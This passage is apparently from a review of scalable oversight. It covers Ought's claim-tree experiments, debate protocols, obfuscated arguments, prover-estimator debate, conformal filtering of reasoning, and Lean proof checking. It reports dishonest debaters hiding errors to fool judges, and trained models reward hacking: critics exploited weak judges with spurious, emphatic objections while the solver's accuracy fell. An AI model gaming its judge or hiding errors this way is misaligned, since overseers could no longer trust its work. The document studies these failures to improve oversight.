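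Together, these studies support a narrower conclusion about transfer than their headline results suggest. Routing worked on fact-checking because the AI's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found no such signal on deception, which is evidence of a real difference between the tasks. Splitting had no established success with human fact-checkers that could transfer, apart from the result on Xu and colleagues' 20 search questions.

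For their other tasks, Shi and colleagues suggest trying displays that show evidence but not the verdict. When a fact is disputed, such a display can include a source that neither the rater nor the AI wrote. But the transcript may be the only evidence of deception, and an AI's selection of passages from it already reflects a judgement about which parts look suspicious.

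## Experiments with human judges: arguments checked one step at a time

People judging an argument often have only the argument and the evidence its author chose to quote. In 2020, Ought tested whether people in this position could still tell good arguments from bad ones if they saw only one step at a time.

### Ought's claim trees

An expert read a complete film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, the expert then defended it with a claim tree, an argument made up of a main claim, the subclaims that support it and the evidence for each. All the evidence came from short quotations from the review. A second expert tried to undermine each step, using only other quotations.

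Judges saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates, such as the 25th, and passed the step if that figure was above a chosen threshold. A tree passed only if every step passed.

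Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added a layer of subclaims, which brought the average to 4.2 steps per tree. The analysis used 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra trees.

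| Depth | True claims accepted | Recall | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0.08 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 0.36 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 0.42 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

These accuracy figures overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false they got 20 of 51 claims right, yet the best settings still produced an accuracy of 0.55. Three other settings at depth 2 gave 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67, and rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Ought also could not tell whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1, because the results differ by only a couple of trees and some judges at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters,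 compared with 400 at depth 1.

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even where the expert had written a false claim. This may be why the best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate. A tree passed only if almost no judge rated any of its steps below 23%, so one sceptical judge could outweigh several trusting ones.

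The judges detected some bad arguments. When Ought used the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. But the other 16 trees for false claims had no step that scored below 25%.

### What a single step could not show

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed.

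One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, in which the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and describes "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as the rest of the review makes fairly clear, since one of them is a college graduate. Ought expressed the problem in probabilities:

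P(claim | quotation) > 0.6, but P(claim | quotation and whole review) < 0.1.

Both quotations are genuine, so checking them word for word against the review would reveal no error. The second expert had to counter them with a reply of at most 200 characters, but the relevant context was scattered across a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long. Factual claims can also mislead out of context, but a fact-checker can look up the activists' ages. Ought's judges had no other source to consult, and the person who chose the quotations was deliberately defending a false claim.

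In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges overlooked missing evidence. The conclusion of one tree was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached a global audience despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's politics, emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban. None of these establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and in fact the reviewer was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review would have shown it.

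In six of the twelve cases, a true claim failed partly because its evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. One reviewer conveys approval of a film by describing what its main character, Ruth, puts up with: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck spewing smoke in traffic, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence shows much about the film's quality.

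Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures, and better quality control might prevent those. Ought also proposed letting the second expert reply in words and building larger trees, but had not tried either. Replies in words would help with leaps like the one about the banned film. Larger trees seem less certain to help with evidence like Ruth's bad week, because dividing the paragraph further would give each judge even less of the overall impression.

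The experiment was small, and it may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. The experts were Ought employees who knew its purpose and were instructed to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Even so, the judges struggled with arguments of roughly four steps about a single page of text.

### True claims with a false implication

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and training rewards them for winning. Unlike an opponent who can only quote, each debater can also make arguments. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the method on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They kept only judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics problem wrong. This gave them attentive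 judges who would still find the debate problems hard.

Early debaters evaded questions and steered away from the weak parts of their arguments, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a fixed structure. Each debater sets out several claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge therefore has to settle only a small question at the end, and the risk that any claim might be examined is meant to keep debaters honest about all of them.

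This structure had a gap similar to the one in Ought's experiment. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together implied something false. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by adding a question to every round about which debater's answer is better, given all the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and explain why the implication is misleading.

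In the banned film example, an honest debater could explain that being excited about a film is different from being excited about its politics. Ought had already asked its judges a similar question, whether the subclaims supported the main claim, and they still missed the unsupported inference. Including the relation between the parts on the list is therefore not enough if nobody is free to explain what is wrong with it.

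Barnes and Christiano needed another rule for claims that depend on one another. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not know which is false. Under the rule, the debater gives A a probability of 50%, and then gives B a probability of 0% assuming A is true. Simply giving each claim 50% would not show that they conflict.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even with these repairs, the format relies on the honest debater to find the weak point and steer the debate towards it. The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always do this. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater with ordinary abilities can often stop the honest one from doing so by using an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

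The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater facing a long, correct argument can say the same. In both cases, the judge sees one side vouch for a complicated argument while the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be sound.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified the primes, although quick tests show that the number is not itself prime. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater cites one of these tests, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

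1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always identify a false claim could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can split each range further, so the debate continues without either side finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried about a general method that works for ordinary subjects. In its purest form, it uses the rule of formal logic that "if A, then F" is true whenever A is false. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. The debater then asserts both A and "if A, then F", which together imply F.

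If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest arguments did not look clearly different from the obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim to favour the honest side. However, Barnes and Christiano did not report how often judges were misled, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for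 the errors, so their evidence does not show how often obfuscation would succeed.

### Small enough to search or robust enough to survive

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a long argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either small enough for a checker to find a single flaw or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

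Factual precision is robust in this sense, because one false claim in a long text barely changes it and a random sample is enough to estimate it. Most biographies are also short enough for a checker to look up every claim. Obfuscation requires statements that neither side can settle, so a writer would have difficulty hiding an error among claims about birthplaces and prizes, where a critic can look up any claim they suspect.

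A long physics argument has neither advantage if every step is necessary. Barnes and Christiano believed the same was true of the arguments behind many important decisions. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a conclusion because they have seen many similar problems. But they may not be able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson could verify step by step.

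A later article, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), describes a protocol that works for arguments short enough to write out in full. One AI system records every step in a form that a person could judge. A second system disputes one step, and the person checks only that step, however long the record is. If the task is to review studies of caffeine and learning, for example, the first system records whether each study has clear methodological flaws, and the second disputes one of those verdicts.

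This is close to fact-checking with a critic who picks the claim to look up. It fails when the AI reached its answer through shortcuts that people cannot follow, because a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long to write. The systems could instead expand only the steps they dispute, but that brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the first system can break a dispute into questions that neither system can answer.

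### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol from 2025 called prover-estimator debate gives the honest side an easier task than finding the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a version that corrects a mistake in the original main theorem. One system, Alice, is the prover and the other, Bob, is the estimator. They proceed as follows:

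1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the probability his new estimates imply. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the person's verdict. Alice gains in proportion to the discrepancy if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

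Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten assertions is false. If he doesn't know which, he can give each a probability of 90% and still be certain that they are not all true. Alice will probably pick an empty range, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. If she divides that range into ten, his estimate for each part is 99%, only one point too low. Alice therefore gains very little, even though Bob never finds the factor.

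Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average gains from dishonesty small with computation comparable to hers. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

The protocol makes Alice's task harder when she is honest, because Bob can attack a true argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its subclaims. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend too delicately on any of its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability with parameter ρ requires that

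P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. This puts a number on Barnes and Christiano's idea of robustness, as three examples show:

| Conclusion | ρ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps of a proof are correct | 100 | If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors coincide, the proof is certain to fail. |
| Most studies support a drug, when two-thirds do | 4 | Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. |
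| At least 80% of a text's claims are supported, when 90% are | about 9 | Overturning the conclusion takes errors in about a ninth of the supported claims. |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the drug example, and the other two figures follow from the same definition. For the proof, ρ grows with the number of steps, but for the drug and the text it stays the same however many studies or claims there are. The limit also holds however the errors are correlated, even if all the studies share a flaw, although whoever estimates the probabilities still has to allow for that possibility.

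Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and a debate lasts three rounds, following random branches finds a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training would start to give a useful signal after on the order of 4³, or 64, debates. If all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10 and the number rises back to about 1,000.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are the only ones available for a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They hope that questions may fall into two groups, with mathematical proofs depending precisely on every step and scientific conclusions resting on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Computers could then check the proofs formally, leaving the scientific conclusions to this kind of debate.

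Beth Barnes admired the technical work but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to stay safe and accept good arguments too. She did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. Another participant in the discussion replied that most people familiar with the problem should still see the result as significant progress.

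Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, a new protocol might reveal whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one.

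*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had already sketched an attempt at such a protocol, in which one side tests the other on similar questions whose answers it already knows. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own choosing and ask Alice which range contains a factor of the product. If she cannot tell, she has no good grounds for her claims about RSA-2048. The article reports that this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

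The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the models were too weak for the task. In the sample debate they show, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the smallest prover hardly changed during training. They did not test obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's central promise remains untested.

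### Weak judges and stronger debaters

Simpler debates between language models have given better results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems while weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. The judge read either the solver's defence of its solution alone or that defence plus comments from a critic, which was free to agree with the solver. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

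The critic helped when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. In one pair where the critic didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the participants had written. Human fact-checkers made a similar mistake when they adopted an AI's verdicts. Extra rounds of rebuttal made almost no difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

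Training a model against a judge tests the judge harder than a fixed set of solutions does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge assessed solutions without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

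The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on how much it could write, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words. Even then, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

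A length limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw, as Ought's 200-character limit did. But without a limit, the judge was more vulnerable to empty persuasion. Fact-checkers face less of a trade-off, because a short quotation from a reliable source is often enough to refute a claim.

These experiments are encouraging for amplification, since weak judges supervised stronger models on problems the judges often could not solve themselves. They support splitting much less, because in both experiments the judge could read the complete solution and the critic mainly pointed out something worth checking. Neither experiment tests whether the judge could have managed with only the part the critic pointed out.

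### Whether people can split problems in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected more broadly in 2022 that people are bad at splitting most problems, and that using this approach to align AI requires them to be good at splitting nearly all of them. He argued that alignment would divide into many subproblems, and a single one that people could not split might ruin the whole effort. He thought that existing organisations provided far more evidence about this than new experiments could, at much lower cost. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets split work well, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world.

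A 2018 experiment gives some support to this view. Programmers worked on problems in relay, each spending ten minutes before passing the code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

The writer Wei Dai replied that companies are a poor guide to what idealised systems could do. According to economic theory, much of the inefficiency in companies comes from employees having different interests. The workers in proposals like Ought's thought experiment are copies of one person, so they share the same goals, and the system can assign any number of them to coordination. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He argued that even when everyone is honest, it is hard to work out which contributions led to a success or a failure.

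Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning workers could go wrong. Someone near the bottom ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, others pass it upwards whether or not it is true. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive of a huge number. Other critics of his argument thought he underrated organisations, since companies regularly achieve things that no individual could, despite their bureaucracy. One predicted that people could keep giving examples for and against splitting up problems without ever settling the matter.

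Factored evaluation avoids part of Wentworth's objection, because the work already exists and its author can often divide it into parts. But his point about a single bad subproblem still applies to verdicts that require every step to be right. In the argument about the banned film, one step the judges could not assess properly was enough to let a false conclusion through. His point matters much less for factual precision, since a checker can leave out a few claims that nobody can settle and still estimate the accuracy of the rest.

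A participant in the discussion suggested that persuasive errors would spread mainly where workers rarely test their answers against reality, and asked whether a tree of workers attached to a science laboratory would do better. Looking up a claim is one such test, and Ought's judges had no equivalent test.

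## Step-by-step checking of mathematical reasoning and formal proofs

A checker cannot look up most steps of a mathematical solution and must instead judge whether each one follows from earlier steps. Because the steps depend on one another, mathematics looks like a hard case for claim-by-claim checking. Checking methods fail when they ignore these dependencies but work better when they record them, and computers now check proofs with more than a million interdependent parts.

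### When deleting one step orphans the next

Some researchers use claim-by-claim checking to remove doubtful claims from a text as well as to score it. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto published a method that scores claims much as Bouchard and colleagues did, by whether they reappear when the model answers again, and deletes those that seem most likely to be false. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%. The method then uses answers that people have already labelled to work out how strict the filter must be for 90% of the shortened answers to contain no false claim. Statisticians call this way of getting a guarantee from labelled examples conformal prediction.

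In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) accept that this may suit biographies but show how it fails on reasoning. One problem in the paper gives four points on a straight line, (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q), and asks for p + q. The table shows the model's eight steps and which of them each of two filters kept.

| Step | True? | Kept when judged singly | Kept by the new method |
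|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2). | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2). | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Solving gives p = 8. | Yes | No | No |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Solving gives q = −16.5. | No (q = −21.5) | No | No |
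| 8. Therefore p + q = −8.5. | No (−13.5) | No | No |

The filter that judged each claim separately removed both false steps, but it also removed step 2. Step 3 then sets "these" equal although the remaining text gives only one slope, and a reader cannot tell where −9/(p − 2) came from. Every remaining claim is true, so the text passes the older standard, but part of the argument is missing. The new method also dropped a true claim, p = 8, but none of the claims it kept depend on it.

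Rubin-Toles and colleagues call their stricter standard coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ meets it if, for every i,

yᵢ can be deduced from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and accepted background knowledge.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deduced" undefined, because a professional mathematician will accept a larger jump than a schoolchild. The background knowledge a solution can assume also depends on the task. It can normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. The standard does not require the text to answer the question, so a coherent passage about something else would pass. The researchers did not find this a problem, because their models consistently tried to answer. But a model rewarded for its claims may stop trying to answer, as the training experiments showed.

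### Filtering with a premise graph

To apply the new standard, the filter uses a premise graph, drawn with an arrow to each claim from every claim it relies on. In the example, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws the graph.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, based on how often it appears in five alternative answers.
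3. The filter removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, and then every claim that relies on a removed one, directly or through other claims.
4. Labelled answers determine how high the threshold can be while keeping errors within the chosen rate.

The best-performing version averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims built on it, so a claim that leads to reliable-looking conclusions is more likely to be kept.

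If the user accepts an error rate α and there are n labelled answers, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 50 labelled answers and α = 10%, between 90% and about 92% of filtered answers should be coherent. This is an average over questions like the labelled ones, so it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is coherent. The upper limit also requires the graphs to be good enough.

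On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. The older filter, which ignores the graph, did not meet the guarantee, since it produced coherent answers less often than the user had asked for on both MATH and the word problems in a second dataset, FELM. Treating each solution as a chain, in which every step relies on the one before, was too cautious on MATH and removed more claims at most settings. It did better on FELM, where the reasoning was more sequential.

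Coherent fragments were also more useful to build on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without this help, the model's error rate was 28%. With the filters set to a 5% error rate, the model's error rate fell to 10% when it started from coherent fragments, but only to 26% when it started from claims filtered individually.

The experiment also tested whether verdicts on individual claims can be combined into a verdict on the whole text. Annotators judged whether each claim in the MATH answers would be true if everything it relied on were true. A simple rule failed any text that contained a failed claim or whose claims lacked a premise they relied on. Separately, annotators judged whole filtered texts for coherence without using the graph. The researchers set their thresholds with the claim-level verdicts, tested them against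 the whole-text verdicts, and found that the guarantee held. Judging individual claims also saved much work, since the number of possible fragments of an answer can grow exponentially with the number of claims.

Most of this depends on the quality of the graphs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues inspected ten graphs from GPT-4o and found all of them adequate, but found only four of ten adequate from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o also struggled with longer answers, which most need splitting.

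When researchers tried to draw premise graphs for the biographies from *FActScore*, the results were nonsensical. Some graphs contained loops, in which a claim relied on itself. The researchers attributed this to biographies having no inherent order of reasoning. A biographical claim is rarely deduced from the others, so a fact-checker can usually do without a premise graph. Success at fact-checking is therefore no evidence that checkers can handle steps that depend on earlier ones.

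### Stricter guarantees and longer problems

Meeting the guarantee means removing many more true claims as the permitted error rate falls. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that at strict settings the original method removes up to 60% of true claims, because its risk score rates unusual steps as risky. In one problem, the method deleted all 12 claims, though all were correct, because the solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely used when it answered again. This flaw is worrying in a tool for overseeing capable AI systems, because their most valuable steps may well be unusual.

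Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scoring rule on 30 features of each claim, including its position in the graph and whether it seemed consistent with its premises. The new rule kept nine of the 12 claims. Across 202 MATH problems, with a target of 97% coherent answers, it raised the average number of claims kept from 0.73 to 1.76, and the share of coherent answers was within half a percentage point of the target. The solutions contained 7.3 claims on average, so the rule still removed about three-quarters of them, and at targets of 98% or higher it removed them all.

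The comparisons also separate the effect of the graph from that of the better scores. With the original scores, using the graph worked better than ignoring it. A trained scoring rule that ignored the graph did worse than the original scores alone, although it had the same features to learn from.

The system in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) checks each step of a scientific solution as the model produces it. In one example, about an object on a slope, the model writes that the normal force does work, which is wrong because the force acts at right angles to the motion. The system rejects the step and has the model continue from the steps that passed. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, Mo and colleagues report a scientific validity of 91.7%, but the system got only 50.1% of the answers right, so coherent steps evidently do not guarantee a correct answer.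 The gain in accuracy is uncertain, since the paper gives GPT-4's score as 45.8% in some places and 43.5% in another, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 49.8%.

### Errors inherited from a false premise

A premise graph can also determine what a checker reads. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models judge each step of a solution using only its premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. They hypothesized that the other steps are distractions.

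This arrangement raises the question of how to treat a step that follows correctly from a false premise. In step 8 of the straight-line problem, the sum 8 + (−16.5) is indeed −8.5, but the answer is wrong because of the mistake in step 7. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. A checker that looked only for local mistakes would pass seven of the eight steps, and the solution would get an additive score of 87.5% despite its wrong answer.

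Their method finds such errors without asking the checker to notice them:

1. A model lists the premises of each step.
2. The model checks the step by itself for mathematical mistakes, and then checks whether it is consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the arrows of the graph and marks every locally correct step that has a faulty premise.

For comparison, the same models read the question and the whole solution up to each step, then classified the step as correct, mistaken or built on a mistake. A small Llama model wrote the solutions, to problems from four mathematics collections. Mukherjee and colleagues reported a gain of 6 to 16 percentage points from the new method. The table shows how two of the models did on solutions to grade-school problems with wrong final answers.

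| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution so far | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains its own error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Inherits an error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Models that read the full context accepted steps too readily and missed almost nine in ten inherited errors. Narrowing the context made them stricter, sometimes too strict. On competition problems with fully correct solutions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. A verdict that requires every step to pass would then reject many correct solutions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's overall accuracy on the competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

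Besides changing what the checker read, the new method asked separate questions about each step and used a program to handle inherited errors, whereas the older method asked for a single classification. Some of the gain may therefore come from dividing the decisions. Another AI model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and the researchers disagreed with five of the 71 error labels they inspected.

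Even so, this is better evidence for divided context than fact-checking provides. Ought's judges also saw one step at a time, but they lacked the parts of the review that would have changed their minds. Here, the premise list is meant to give the checker exactly what it needs. Somebody still has to read the solution to make the list, but deciding which earlier steps a step uses can be easier than deciding whether it is right. The three best models at this task found about 90% of the premises or more. Their lists often included unnecessary steps, but this does less harm than omitting a necessary one.

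### Proofs in Lean

A language model that draws a premise graph can get both the arrows and the verdicts wrong. Proof assistants remove most of that uncertainty. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics introduced in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking. An author writes every definition, statement and proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each proof follows the rules of logic.

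Lean's kernel can check a theorem using only the relevant definitions and the exact statements of the earlier theorems it depends on, without re-reading their proofs. Suppose one theorem establishes that a − b is positive, and a later step needs b − a to be positive. In prose, an author might describe both as "the difference is positive", and a reader checking the later step alone could miss the mismatch. In Lean these are different statements, so the kernel will not accept one in place of the other.

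On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files, more than any person could check in a reasonable time, but Lean's users certified the proof the next day.

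*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the Lean code without errors and obtained the same exported proof, which several programs then checked. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks run at the University of Waterloo. In one, an independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the results depend.

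This is an extreme form of factored evaluation, and it meets the conditions under which checking the parts amounts to checking the whole. The kernel checks each declaration using exact premises. Anything assumed without proof appears in a list of axioms, and Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard ones. The combining rule is also clear, because the proof passes only if every declaration does. However, a kernel that wrongly rejected even one declaration in a million would reject a valid proof of this size about three times in four.

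The checkers could still share a flaw. But third parties had written several of them independently and in different programming languages, so they are less likely to share a programming mistake than language models trained on similar data. Two also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities also guarded against deliberate cheating by running these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

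The case is also an example of amplification. Simple programs with no mathematical insight determined that a proof was correct, although no mathematician had been able to find one in more than 160 years. An obfuscated argument would fail the check, because Lean accepts no unproved statement except a declared axiom. The author must therefore write out every step. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues still described translating ordinary language into Lean as challenging and noted that it often assumes a known solution. Alpöge and Claude instead produced a new proof directly in Lean, at a length that no human author would attempt.

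### A sign error in three manuscripts

When the links between steps are written in ordinary mathematical prose, an error can go unnoticed until after publication, as happened with an OpenAI release a few weeks earlier. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

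These two papers inherited their error, like step 8 in the straight-line problem. A reader who accepted the construction could have checked every later step and found no mistake. But once somebody found the mistake, the dependence between the papers also showed which other results had to be discarded.

OpenAI had warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's notes: "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three withdrawals are little evidence of how many errors remain in the other manuscripts, but they show that one wrong sign can get past whatever checks preceded publication and undermine several papers. Lean would have rejected an argument that relied on the wrong sign.

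The Riemann proof contains far more dependent steps than those three papers, so dependence alone cannot be the obstacle. The two cases differ in how exactly the author has stated the dependencies. If every step lists its premises precisely, a checker can judge each one without the rest of the work, and a program can trace the consequences of any failure. If the premises are vague or missing, the checker has to reconstruct them, and may produce something more sensible than what the author relied on.

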